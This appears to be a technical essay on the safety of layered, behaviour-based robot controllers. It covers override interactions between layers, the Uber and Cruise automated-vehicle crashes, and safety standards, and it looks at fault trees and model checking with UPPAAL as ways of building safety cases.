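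Gat describes a robot, Alfred, whose avoidance routine didn't turn it at all when an obstacle lay straight ahead, because the sonar readings favoured neither left nor right. For wandering, Alfred had an extra routine that turned it one way and then the other, through a wider angle each time, until it could drive forward for a set distance. Gat warns that without a precaution like this, the robot can get stuck in an endless loop. To widen the angle, the routine has to store information about the recent past, which a purely reactive behaviour does not do.

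Alternation between behaviours is more dangerous when it makes the robot drive back and forth. If one behaviour approaches a person who is more than half a metre away and another retreats from anything closer, the robot will repeatedly approach that person and back away. Each retreat is a correct response to the person in front, but it may drive the robot into somebody behind.

### One sensor beneath several layers

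Layers can use different sensors, but all three layers of Brooks's 1986 robot depended on one ring of sonars. The modules that made the robot retreat (Runaway), detour (Avoid) and halt (Collide) all relied on the same sonar map, and level 2 also used sonar to pick its goals.

Gat points out that reactive robots with ultrasonic sensors sometimes hit obstacles because a mirror-like reflection hides them. On Brooks's robot, all the layers could miss the same smooth surface if it was at an awkward angle, including the emergency halt that was meant to back up the other behaviours.

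Calculations that treat layers as independent protection can underestimate risk when the layers share a sensor. Suppose a sonar ring misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and an engineer assumes that three layers each have a separate chance to detect it. Multiplying the probabilities gives one miss in a billion encounters. But if all three layers read the same ring, they miss the obstacle together, and the actual rate is still one in 1,000.

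The usual remedy is to add a second kind of sensor with different weaknesses, such as the feelers Brooks planned. Alfred could detect a collision from the current in its drive motors, but only after it had hit something. It also made better use of its sonars by slowing down at once after any single reading of an obstacle and speeding up again only after a succession of clear readings. Gat reports that the robot reliably slowed down in cluttered places even when many of the echoes went astray.

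That speed routine stores information, though only very briefly. Gat argues that a robot may benefit from remembering a wall that was in front of it a moment ago, since the wall is probably still there even if the sonar no longer detects it. Brooks's followers distrusted stored information because it can stop matching the world. But if a robot stores nothing, its controller cannot account for anything the sensors miss at that moment.

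### Small changes low down

One way to repair the robot that hits obstacles at 0.92 m/s is to limit the delivery layer to 1.23 m/s. The designer then has to know Stop's reaction time, braking rate and trigger distance to write a layer that was supposed to need no such knowledge. Another way is to have Stop calculate its trigger distance from the current speed, which means changing a finished layer and making it depend on a speed sensor.

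In the third repair, the designer changes only one number, raising Stop's trigger distance from 1.0 m to 1.5 m. But another layer follows a person at a distance of 1.2 m, so Stop now triggers whenever that layer is working properly. The designer then increases the following distance to 1.7 m. At that range the camera loses people in crowds, so the search behaviour starts too often and needs adjusting as well.

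Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone ran into this problem when they built an aircraft controller with the subsumption architecture. Their main finding, reported in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), was that the architecture is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently, and the layers become increasingly complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

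They also tried Brooks's proposal for keeping modules apart, in which behaviours do not send each other messages but react to the changes that other behaviours make in the world. They found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. For example, an aircraft descending slowly fifty metres above the ground is correct just short of a runway and alarming almost anywhere else, but its altimeter reads the same in both places. A behaviour that responds only to the altimeter can't detect whether its response is right for the situation. Some other module has to supply the context, which makes the two modules depend on each other again.

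Hartley and Pipitone found that deciding which of two behaviours ranked higher was sometimes completely artificial, and that a low-level behaviour sometimes ought to override a high-level one. Gat reads this as an attack on the method's most basic principle, since the architecture can combine behaviours only by letting higher layers override lower ones. Gat adds that the architecture does not enforce building and debugging layer by layer, which depends on the designer's discipline.

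Another early user, Arnold (1989), reported related difficulties in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*. Arnold built a simulator for trying out layered controllers and listed code duplication, the complexity of large systems and the level of commitment of each layer among the issues that emerged. These are individual builders' reports on their own projects, not controlled comparisons, but Arnold and the pair who built the aircraft controller both ran into trouble with growing complexity while trying to use the architecture.

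Brooks wrote that his level 0 worked with very coarsely calibrated sonars and a wide range of formulas for the push of an obstacle, so small changes did not matter much for that layer. But his claim covers only level 0, in which one behaviour makes the robot flee and another makes it halt. With level 1 running, the same rough calibration made the robot overshoot. Avoid and Runaway both use Feelforce's output, so changing the formula would also move the spots where the robot gets stuck with level 2 running.

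### Herbert, Tooth and Rocky III

Gat's best-known criticism concerns Herbert, the can-collecting robot from Brooks's laboratory. Herbert was the most capable robot anyone had built with the subsumption architecture, but Gat called it "very unreliable". Gat found no record of it ever completing a can retrieval without a flaw, and wrote that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat suspected that the architecture had reached its limit because it gives designers no way to manage complexity.

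By contrast, Tooth, a robot finished in 1989, and Rocky III, which followed a year later, both ran many dozens of trials without failing. Tooth measured 30 by 20 centimetres and ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Rocky III could do something similar outdoors.

They had layers too, but the higher layer gave the lower one input or advice instead of replacing its result. Alfred's avoidance routine, for example, turned the robot away if an obstacle lay to one side, and followed a heading commanded by the higher layer only if there was no such obstacle.

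Treating the delivery layer's commands as advice would have prevented the crash in the stopping example. The delivery layer would request 1.5 m/s, and a lower layer responsible for speed would limit it to 1.2 m/s. The limit would need to appear in only one place, next to the behaviour that depends on it, and the designer of the next layer wouldn't need to know about it. Advice alone would not solve the docking problem, because the lower layer would still keep the robot from touching the dock until somebody gave it a safe way to make an exception.

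The comparison is weak evidence about architectures. Gat concedes that Herbert was far more ambitious, since it found its cans with a vision system based on projected light. The three robots differed in task, sensors and builders as well as in how their layers communicated, and Gat had published work on both Tooth and Rocky III. Those two robots were also seriously limited, because changing their task meant rewriting the control program.

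The two designs overlap, because the headings that Pathplan sends to Avoid in Brooks's 1986 robot are advice in Gat's sense.

### What early testing catches

In defence of Brooks's method, it exposes interactions early. Because he tested each new layer together with those beneath it, the newest layer and its wires were the obvious places to look if the robot started to misbehave. A team building a sense-plan-act robot doesn't see the stages work together until the end, when a fault could be in many more places.

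The record of collision-free driving supports him. Gat, a critic, calls the early success of subsumption robots at this task dramatic, and recalls them zipping around the laboratory while robots of the older kind were still planning. Avoiding collisions is the most important ability for safety, and these robots did it better than anything else they attempted.

Testing on the real machine would also catch many of the failures described here. The 1.5 m/s robot will crash the first time it is driven at a wall from the far end of a corridor, but testers may not run that test. Suppose the robot accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and the laboratory is so cluttered that it never has more than two metres of clear floor ahead. It will have reached only 1.0 m/s when Stop triggers. Even if it keeps accelerating during the reaction time, it needs about 0.8 m to stop, so it passes every test. In a hospital corridor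 with 3.5 m of clear floor, it reaches 1.5 m/s before Stop triggers, and it crashes.

The tests in a cluttered laboratory used a real robot with every layer running, but they cover only the speeds, loads and obstacles that occurred there.

The number of combinations is a further difficulty. Ten behaviours make 45 pairs, and if each can be active or inactive there are 1,024 combinations, not counting differences in the order in which they take over or how long each override lasts. A designer who tests each new layer for an afternoon will see the common combinations many times but may never see the rare ones. Early testing is a good way to build a robot that usually works, but certifiers must also consider the rare cases.

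### Tempe, 2018

Two accidents on public roads involved the same kinds of interaction. Neither car was a subsumption system, because both planned their movements using detailed maps and predictions of what other road users would do. But in each car, several functions could affect the brakes or the motor, and the outcome depended on which had control.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and it was travelling at 39 mph just before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

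The Volvo's factory emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. The second problem is a missing arbitration rule. The engineers dealt with it by disabling the system that could brake harder.

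Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system would probably have done worse. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested the same model of car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

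Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the history of her movement each time the classification changed. Without that history, it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Gat's robot has much the same weakness, because it keeps no record of a wall once its sonar stops detecting it.

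The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second, to give it time to check that the hazard was real, or the human operator time to take over. Uber called this action suppression, and introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. At about 42 mph, the car covered some 19 metres in that second. By then, braking within the system's limit of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the crash. The design did not allow hard braking only to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

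A one-second delay makes some sense if an alert person is ready to brake. But the system didn't warn the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and respond. It also faulted Uber for failing to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The Volvo braking, the delay and the operator each had a role in Uber's reasoning about safety, and the delay was acceptable only if the operator was paying attention.

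After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking switched on. The two companies agreed which system takes priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command emergency braking. Uber also removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

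### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, along with a law firm's report on how the company dealt with regulators.

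The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a severe collision, and to pull over to the outermost lane after a milder one. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had taken the impact. The collision detector determined this from tracking data from the moment before impact, when the car's lidar (a laser scanner) could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The detector recorded a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her, so the system selected the pullover response.

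The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again at 1.83 seconds. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept its position as a stopping place. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor.

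Pulling over is sensible for a damaged car because a car standing in traffic is a hazard, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The controller replaced a successful stop with a pull-over without checking that condition. The car finally halted because a fault-monitoring function detected one rear wheel turning differently from the others and treated this as a loss of driving ability. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged the woman under it up to 100 feet.

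Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculates that it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, and concludes that this may not have been possible. Koopman replies that there was physically enough time. But the woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so a taxi that first reacted to her landing would have had to detect her and decide to brake instantly. Koopman has a better case on anticipation. Almost five seconds before the impact, the taxi's own predictions showed the woman and the other car on paths consistent with a collision, but the system did not consider how such a collision would affect its own lane.

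A pull-over aims to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. In his view, a car that had just lost track of a pedestrian in a likely collision should not have moved again until someone in the remote assistance centre gave permission. Staff there connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Requiring permission would leave cars standing in the road after minor bumps until somebody answered, and San Francisco officials were already in dispute with Cruise over taxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

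## What must a safety case for a layered controller show?

Before a robot goes into service, its developers have to give the certifier five kinds of material:

- a list of hazards
- safety requirements, each with a required integrity, meaning how dependably the robot must meet it
- a design that links every requirement to the parts that meet it
- evidence that the parts and the whole robot do meet the requirements
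- a procedure for handling later changes

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal assessment that the risk of using a system is acceptable. A certificate therefore does not prove that the robot is safe.

The hardest part of a safety case for a layered controller is linking requirements to parts. If Brooks's 1986 robot must not drive into people, several modules must together meet that requirement, and any module that can suppress one of them can undo its work. One of them, Avoid, also serves a second requirement, that the robot should wander. Barchanski, in *Development of Safe and Secure Control Software for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, calls such a many-to-many arrangement tightly coupled and advises against it because a failure in one part quickly affects others. Barchanski prefers designs in which several parts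 may serve one requirement but each part serves only one, so that engineers can trace a faulty part back to a faulty requirement.

The links should start from the hazard. In Barchanski's example, the hazard is a robot moving with its arm extended. The safety constraint is that the robot must not do this, and the designer links that constraint to each design decision that enforces it. In a subsumption architecture, those include decisions about every wire through which one behaviour can restart the wheels while another is using the arm.

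The override rules also have to be complete and unambiguous. Barchanski gives a specification in which a reset command puts a robot into its operational mode, while another rule keeps the robot in a fault mode once it has detected a fault. If somebody presses reset after a fault, both rules apply, and the specification does not define which takes priority. Brooks similarly did not define which signal gets through if several wires suppress the same input.

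### Standards for software that can override other software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronics and software that carry out safety functions. Under its second edition (2010), developers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in frequent use, such as an obstacle stop, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing alone can hardly establish such a rate, because engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to be 95 percent confident of it, or more than 340 years with one robot. The standard therefore also governs how developers specify, write, check and modify the software.

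Under IEC 61508, if safety and non-safety functions share a system, developers must treat all the software as safety-related unless they can show that a failure in the non-safety part cannot harm the safety functions. A wire that lets a delivery layer suppress an obstacle stop makes such harm possible, so the team must either remove the wire or develop the delivery layer to the same integrity level as the stop. The rule also covers shared memory and processor time, so running the two on one computer needs a justification even if no wire connects them. These requirements remove much of the appeal of being able to add layers with little effort.

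ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and both of its parts appeared in new editions in 2025. It requires the emergency stop, which a person triggers, to take precedence over all the robot's other controls, so no layer may suppress it.

ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and ISO's robotics committee later set out to widen it to service robots in general. The 2014 edition requires designers to ensure that a robot's wrong autonomous decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. This requirement is the closest any of the three standards comes to addressing layered control, where arbitration can pick the wrong behaviour even when every component is working.

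None of the three has rules written for layered behaviours. In 2018 Fisher and colleagues judged that, with a few exceptions, standards and regulators ignored autonomy. The developer of a layered robot therefore has to work out how the general rules apply to each override and argue for that interpretation in the safety case.

### The York method

The York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues sets out a method called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) for building such an argument. The method has eight stages, and the current version, 1.1, mainly revises the last. Engineers carry out the stages alongside ordinary safety work and return to earlier ones as they learn more. For an office delivery robot, the stages would go roughly as follows.

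1. **Operating context.** The engineers write down what the robot does by itself, where it works and what situations it will meet. Detail matters here. An entry for "walls" is too coarse if some walls are translucent, because a laser scanner can miss them.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** For each decision, they tabulate the true situation, what the robot has detected and the available options. With an object in its path, the robot can carry on, slow down, steer round it or stop. Carrying on leads to a collision, but stopping may also be hazardous if it blocks the way.
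3. **Safe operating concept.** They set requirements on the outward behaviour of the whole robot, such as the distance it keeps from people. They may add a reduced operating domain, for example a low speed limit after a long-range sensor fails.
4. **Safety requirements.** They divide these requirements among subsystems and then components, and justify at each step that the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the general ones.
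5. **Design.** They justify the architecture, including any runtime monitors and any backup components, which need to differ from the parts they back up.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for anything else the design could do. A robot can meet every stated requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions.
7. **Operation outside the context.** They show that the robot recognises when it has left the conditions in stage 1 and has a low-risk response. A robot near the boundary may flip rapidly between the two states, so they may have it stay in the cautious one for a minimum time.
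8. **Verification.** They choose and justify the tests and analyses, carry them out and attach the results to the argument.

Overrides come up mainly in stages 5 and 6. Engineers add each wire between behaviours for a purpose, and they have to find out what else it makes possible. If they change the design to remove a hazardous failure, they must repeat the failure analysis to check that the change has not introduced another.

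SACE covers only one robot at a time and only the work before deployment, and it relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe".

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2020), another British source, places arbitration more explicitly. Hawkins and colleagues cite a later edition, SCSC-153B. The 2020 edition sorts objectives into three levels. The computation level covers the software and hardware that turn an input into an output, the architecture level covers how computations fit together into a system, and the platform level covers what the finished machine should do.

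The architecture-level objectives cover tolerance, information provision and adaptation. Tolerance is the most relevant to layers, since the group associates this level with coping with faults, through measures such as sensor health checks and sanity checks on a planned route. Arbitration belongs at this level too. Otherwise, a team could check each behaviour's calculations and test the finished robot without checking arbitration itself. The Safety Critical Systems Club acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had yet applied the objectives to an entire autonomous system. It also did not vary its demands with how critical a function is, so the objectives cannot replace the integrity levels of IEC 61508.

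### A safety case for three behaviours

A hospital robot might have three behaviours. Deliver drives it along corridors, Dock takes it onto its charger, and Stop brakes when the laser scanner detects anything within 2.0 m. Stop reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², like the wheeled robot in the earlier stopping example. That robot needed 1.9 m to stop safely when it and a person were moving towards each other at 1.0 m/s, so the hospital robot would stop with 10 cm to spare in the same situation. Dock may make Stop ignore readings that match the charger, but only while the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s or less.

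The top claim might be that the robot never touches a person while it is moving, in these corridors and with people walking at up to 1.0 m/s. Four claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Can tests of one layer support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The description of the corridors is right | Site surveys, records of how people move | No layer is involved |
| B. The scanner detects people before they come within 2.0 m | Sensor trials with people of different sizes and clothing | Yes |
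| C. Stop halts the robot in time if it takes control at up to 1.0 m/s with nobody closer than 2.0 m | Calculation, braking trials | Yes |
| D. Neither Deliver nor Dock defeats Stop | Analysis and tests of all three together | No |

Deliver's ability to find the right ward does not appear in the table, because it is a liveness property.

The safety case depends most on Claim D, which has four parts. No wire, priority or timer may block Stop's command to the wheels, apart from Dock's exception for the charger. The robot must be travelling at 1.0 m/s or less whenever Stop takes control. The other behaviours must not slow the computer so much that Stop reacts late. When Stop releases the wheels, the next behaviour must not drive into a person who is still there. The Cruise taxi failed this last requirement when it moved off again after stopping.

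Tests of Stop alone cannot support claim D. Let *R* be Stop's region of validity, and let *T* be the set of states in which Stop may take control when all three behaviours are running. Braking trials show that the robot halts in time from the states in *R*. The safety case also needs

*T* ⊆ *R*

which means that the robot is always in *R* when Stop takes over. In a trial of Stop alone, the tester picks the starting state, so the result contains no information about *T*. A trial of Dock alone does not help either, because Stop is not running and Dock has nothing to override. A trial with both running and an empty charging bay would pass even if Dock's exception were so broad that it also hid a patient sitting beside the charger.

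### Adding a fourth behaviour

If the hospital adds a behaviour called Follow, which accompanies a nurse at 1.4 m/s, the robot will need 1.26 m and 1.6 seconds to stop from that speed. A person walking towards it covers another 1.6 m in that time, so the total is 2.86 m, but Stop still triggers at 2.0 m.

If Follow sometimes sends no output and the team changes nothing else, the robot can still do everything it could do before, and Follow adds new possibilities, so *T* can grow but not shrink. The evidence for claim C remains good as long as the brakes, the load and the computer's timing stay the same, but the team has to argue claim D again. Brooks's rule of leaving finished layers alone preserves only the evidence about those layers. IEC 61508 also requires developers to analyse the impact of a software change first and then return to the earliest development stage the change affects.

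A designer can limit how much of the safety case the team must re-examine after adding a behaviour. If a component that no layer can override limits the wheels to 1.0 m/s, the speed part of claim D holds for Follow and for any later behaviour. The team would still have to examine the wires, the timing and the moment when Stop hands back control.

The case can also fail without any new software. Fisher and colleagues note that certifiers often assume engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand, and that these hazards will not change during the system's life. In a hospital, worn brake pads or a new floor polish could lengthen a robot's stopping distance. Fisher and colleagues propose that an autonomous system should carry a model of its own parts and a model of the safety limits from its certification, so that it can detect when it is about to exceed those limits. For example,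 if a sensor that normally reports 20 times a second drops to 10, the system can treat it as faulty and stop relying on it. Wrong readings that arrive on time are harder to detect. People would still have to decide whether the changed robot was acceptable and whether to renew its certificate.

### Harper and the Warsaw landing

*Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, 2000) examines why safety engineers struggle with controllers that choose their own actions. One of the two main reasons it gives is that formal methods, which use mathematical logic to check software, help with verification but not with validation. For example, a proof that Stop triggers at exactly 2.0 m does not establish that 2.0 m is enough.

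The other reason is an assumption built into the failure rates that certifiers demand. Advice for large aircraft, which Harper takes as the example, starts from about one fatal accident per million flying hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems cause about a tenth of these. If an aircraft type has about 100 possible system failures that could cause an accident, each may occur at a rate of at most

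(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

The other nine-tenths of accidents come from human error, weather and similar causes. Harper points out that this split assumes a pilot handles every interaction between the aircraft and its surroundings, while the systems only carry out the pilot's commands. A controller that picks its own response to bad weather can make the mistakes that the calculation attributes to the pilot, and the system has no allowance for them. Harper thought it an open question whether anyone could ever claim 10⁻⁹ for autonomous behaviour.

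Harper illustrates the point with a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway after landing at Warsaw in severe weather on 14 September 1993. The wheel brakes, and the spoilers that slow the aircraft and press it onto the ground, were meant to work only after sensors detected weight on the wheels. The pilots had wrong information about the wind, and the aircraft touched down too fast and banked to one side. Its wings were still producing lift, so its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels, and the brakes and spoilers came on too late.

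Harper argues that the braking system behaved correctly, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. On this view the design had no flaw, and the surroundings disturbed the aircraft more than any correct decision could handle. Harper wrote partly from memory of press reports and mainly blamed air traffic control. The Polish investigators' report instead attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, and listed the design features that limited braking among the factors that affected those decisions.

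The investigators' view is more useful to somebody writing a safety case. The braking logic worked as intended, but its designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon have its weight firmly on its wheels. A safety case would have had to state that assumption as a claim and support it for every wind and landing speed the aircraft might meet. Any behaviour that takes control only under some condition depends on a similar claim. In the hospital robot, Dock's exception depends on the claim that only a charger produces readings like a charger's.

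Harper concludes that outside disturbances may keep the risk above some minimum, however well the controller works. If so, there may be little point in reducing the chance of internal failure much below about a tenth of the risk from the surroundings. To use this rule, a certifier would need data on how often disturbances of each size occur, which Harper left for later work. Harper advised anyone who already had to put artificial intelligence into a safety-critical product to redesign the product without the AI, isolate the AI behind conventional safety interlocks, or withdraw from the project.

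### Fault trees for a behaviour network

Kiekbusch (2016), in *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control*, adapted standard safety analysis to a large layered controller. Her robot, RAVON, was an off-road vehicle from Kaiserslautern weighing about 750 kg, with more than 400 components in its control network. Its lowest layer, the safety layer, could override driving commands from the layers above, which reverses Brooks's order.

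RAVON used the iB2C architecture, with its partial inhibition. If *s* is the stimulation a behaviour receives and *i* is its inhibition, both between 0 and 1, its activation is

*ι* = *s*(1 − *i*).

A fully stimulated behaviour with an inhibition of 0.75 has an activation of 0.25. Its activity, which measures its influence on the network, cannot exceed 0.25. When several behaviours compete, a fusion behaviour can pass on the command of the most active one.

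Kiekbusch first analysed the network's structure. Her software represents behaviours as points and connections as arrows in a graph, then searches it for wiring mistakes. In a small made-up network, it found a loop of behaviours that stimulated one another, which iB2C's rules forbid. It also found a behaviour that had no influence because it sent out data but received no stimulation.

The software can also trace every behaviour whose signals can reach a given behaviour. This would help with claim D, because a behaviour that cannot reach Stop or the motor commands cannot defeat Stop through the wiring. It could still defeat Stop by driving the robot into a bad position or by slowing a shared computer. The checks are automatic, so a team could easily repeat them after adding each layer.

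Kiekbusch next used fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of the faults below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. Because iB2C behaviours all have the same interface, she could use one fault tree template for every ordinary behaviour. A behaviour gives a faulty output if its data or its activity value is wrong. Either error can come from a faulty calculation or a wiring fault. Wrong data can also come from faulty input, which the engineer traces back to the behaviour or sensor that supplied it, and a wrong activity value can also come from wrong activation.

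In her example, the unwanted event was a collision between RAVON and an obstacle. It could happen only if the safety bumper failed and either the software gave a wrong command or the motors did not carry out its commands. She followed one branch down to three behaviours that slow the robot when a laser scanner detects something ahead. They cover the left, centre and right of the area in front, and she joined them with an AND gate, reasoning that all three had to be wrong for the robot to crash.

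The analysis then yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults enough to cause the collision. Every cut set contained a bumper fault, and sensor and wiring faults also appeared often. Kiekbusch did not calculate a probability, partly because many of the robot's parts were custom-built and had no known failure rates.

The AND gate looks too optimistic. By her own description, each of the three behaviours handles only its own sector, so a post directly ahead might appear only in the centre one, and a single fault there would make the robot miss it. Under the fusion rule, a behaviour that wrongly reports high activity and a high speed would also displace the correct commands of the other two. An OR gate would be safer in both cases. The bumper's place in the tree is also too optimistic, because a bumper has to touch the obstacle before it can stop the robot.

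Barchanski argues more generally that fault trees handle accidents caused by interactions between components poorly, because they consist of separate failure events. When Follow drives the hospital robot at 1.4 m/s, Kiekbusch's template has no event for the cause, since the calculations and wires are all as the designers intended. An engineer could add an event called "Stop takes control outside its region of validity", but would have to know about the problem already. Kiekbusch accepted that none of these techniques could prove the absence of failures, and turned to model checking to do so.

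### Are small modules easier to analyse?

Harper nevertheless expected layered controllers to be easier to analyse for safety, at least qualitatively, than robots that plan from a central model of the world. Because the modules do not have to synchronise, the controller can omit much of the machinery that makes conventional computer systems complex. In a sense-plan-act robot, one mistake in the central model can also affect every later decision. Harper cites a demonstration in which an automated car suddenly steered left when its vision system encountered a shadow about four inches wide, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel, though Harper could only guess that a central model was to blame.

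Barchanski adds that behaviours with different sensors can compensate for one another's failures. In his example, a robot approaches a smooth, dark object at an angle. The sonar gets no echo, so the first avoidance behaviour does nothing. The infrared detector misses the object too, and the robot hits it at a dead spot on its bumper. The motors draw too much current as they push, which triggers a fourth behaviour that backs the robot away. The same sequence would also work for a robot with a broken sonar, although nobody wrote code to diagnose the fault.

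This is good evidence that the robot can keep working, but weaker evidence that it is safe around people. Two of the four behaviours respond only after contact, so only the sonar and the infrared detector protect people. The robot may also run for weeks with a failed sonar without warning its owner, and a certifier would want that fault reported. Barchanski accepts that purely reactive robots cannot monitor their own performance.

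Kiekbusch's work partly supports the counter-view. Her fault tree template worked because the behaviours were small and uniform, which would be much harder to achieve with one large planning program. But she found that the interconnections become more complex as a robot gains functions, and that faults in them are hard to locate. Small modules make claims B and C easier to support. The difficulty of claim D depends on how many behaviours can affect the safety function. A large network in which only one behaviour can override Stop may need a shorter argument than a robot with ten behaviours that can all suppress one another.

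## Can model checking verify a whole behaviour network?

Claim D in the hospital robot's safety case, that neither Deliver nor Dock defeats Stop, covers every situation the three behaviours can get into together. Tests reach only some of these situations, but model checking covers them all, at least for a simplified description of the robot. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with permitted steps between them and writes the requirement as a formula. A program called a model checker then explores every state those steps can reach. If a sequence of steps breaks the requirement, the program outputs that sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise, the requirement holds for every run of the model.

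Suppose a model contains only three true-or-false facts: whether something is in front of the robot, whether Dock is running and whether Stop is braking. The model has eight possible states. If a wire lets Dock suppress Stop completely, the checker will reach a state with something in front, Dock running and Stop not braking, and will list the steps that led there. It would find the hazard behind the accident with the toddler at the charging dock even if nobody had considered that a toddler might be there.

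### A suppressor as a timed automaton

Brooks's overrides last for fixed periods, so a model of them needs clocks. A timed automaton is a diagram of locations joined by edges, with one or more clocks that all run at the same speed. An edge can have a guard, which is a condition for taking it, and an update, which resets a clock or changes a variable. A location can have an invariant, which is a condition that must stay true while the automaton is in that location.

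The suppressor that Simpson and colleagues wrote in occam-pi converts easily to this form. Its code is a loop with five branches, each of which becomes an edge. The automaton needs two locations (Passing and Suppressing), a clock *x* and a time constant *T*.

| Location | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | Lower layer sends a message | The message goes through |
| Passing | Higher layer sends a message | The message goes through, *x* restarts from 0, and the automaton moves to Suppressing |
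| Suppressing | Higher layer sends a message | The message goes through |
| Suppressing | Lower layer sends a message | The switch discards the message |
| Suppressing | *x* reaches *T* | The automaton returns to Passing |

An invariant of *x* ≤ *T* on Suppressing makes the last step happen on time. Brooks left open whether a second suppressing message restarts the timer. In this table, that depends on whether the third row also sets *x* to 0, and nobody can prove anything about a suppression network until somebody has made that choice. A checker would find the gap that let Runaway's commands through to Turn if the row doesn't reset *x*, and no gap if it does.

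UPPAAL, a model checker from Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark, accepts networks of timed automata. Its main types of query are these:

| Query | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| `E<> p` | Some run reaches a state where *p* is true | Reachability |
| `A[] p` | *p* is true in every reachable state | Safety |
| `A<> p` | Every run eventually reaches a state where *p* is true | Liveness |
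| `p --> q` | Whenever *p* is true, *q* eventually follows | Liveness |

For the requirement "if an obstacle is near, the forward command is zero", an engineer could write

`A[] (obstacle_near imply forward_cmd == 0)`

or search for a violation with

`E<> (obstacle_near && forward_cmd != 0)`

The requirement holds if the answer to the second query is no. Kiekbusch writes her queries for the off-road robot RAVON this way, but her model has no variable for the forward command, so she asks whether the behaviour that slows the robot is active.

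### Five automata for one behaviour

In 2007, an earlier group at Kaiserslautern used a different modelling language to verify several requirements for part of RAVON's controller, but the number of states was already large. Kiekbusch built on a later method that she developed with Christopher Armbrust and other colleagues, which represents each behaviour as five small automata in UPPAAL.

The automata use the signals of the iB2C architecture: stimulation *s*, inhibition *i*, activation *ι* = *s*(1 − *i*), activity *a*, which cannot exceed *ι*, and target rating *r*, which falls to 0 when the behaviour has achieved its goal. If several behaviours inhibit the same one, *i* is the strongest of their signals. On the robot, all these signals range from 0 to 1, but the model allows only 0 and 1, so activation is 1 only if *s* is 1 and *i* is 0.

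One automaton records whether the behaviour is stimulated, and another records which other behaviours are inhibiting it. Both signal any change to a third, which calculates the activation. The fourth handles activity and may switch to Active at any moment after the behaviour has been activated, or never. The fifth may switch the target rating between satisfied and unsatisfied at any moment.

These free choices replace code that the model leaves out. A real behaviour has a transfer function, which turns sensor readings into commands such as a velocity, and another function that sets its activity. The checker tries activity both on and off, so the cases it explores include every on-or-off choice the real code could make.

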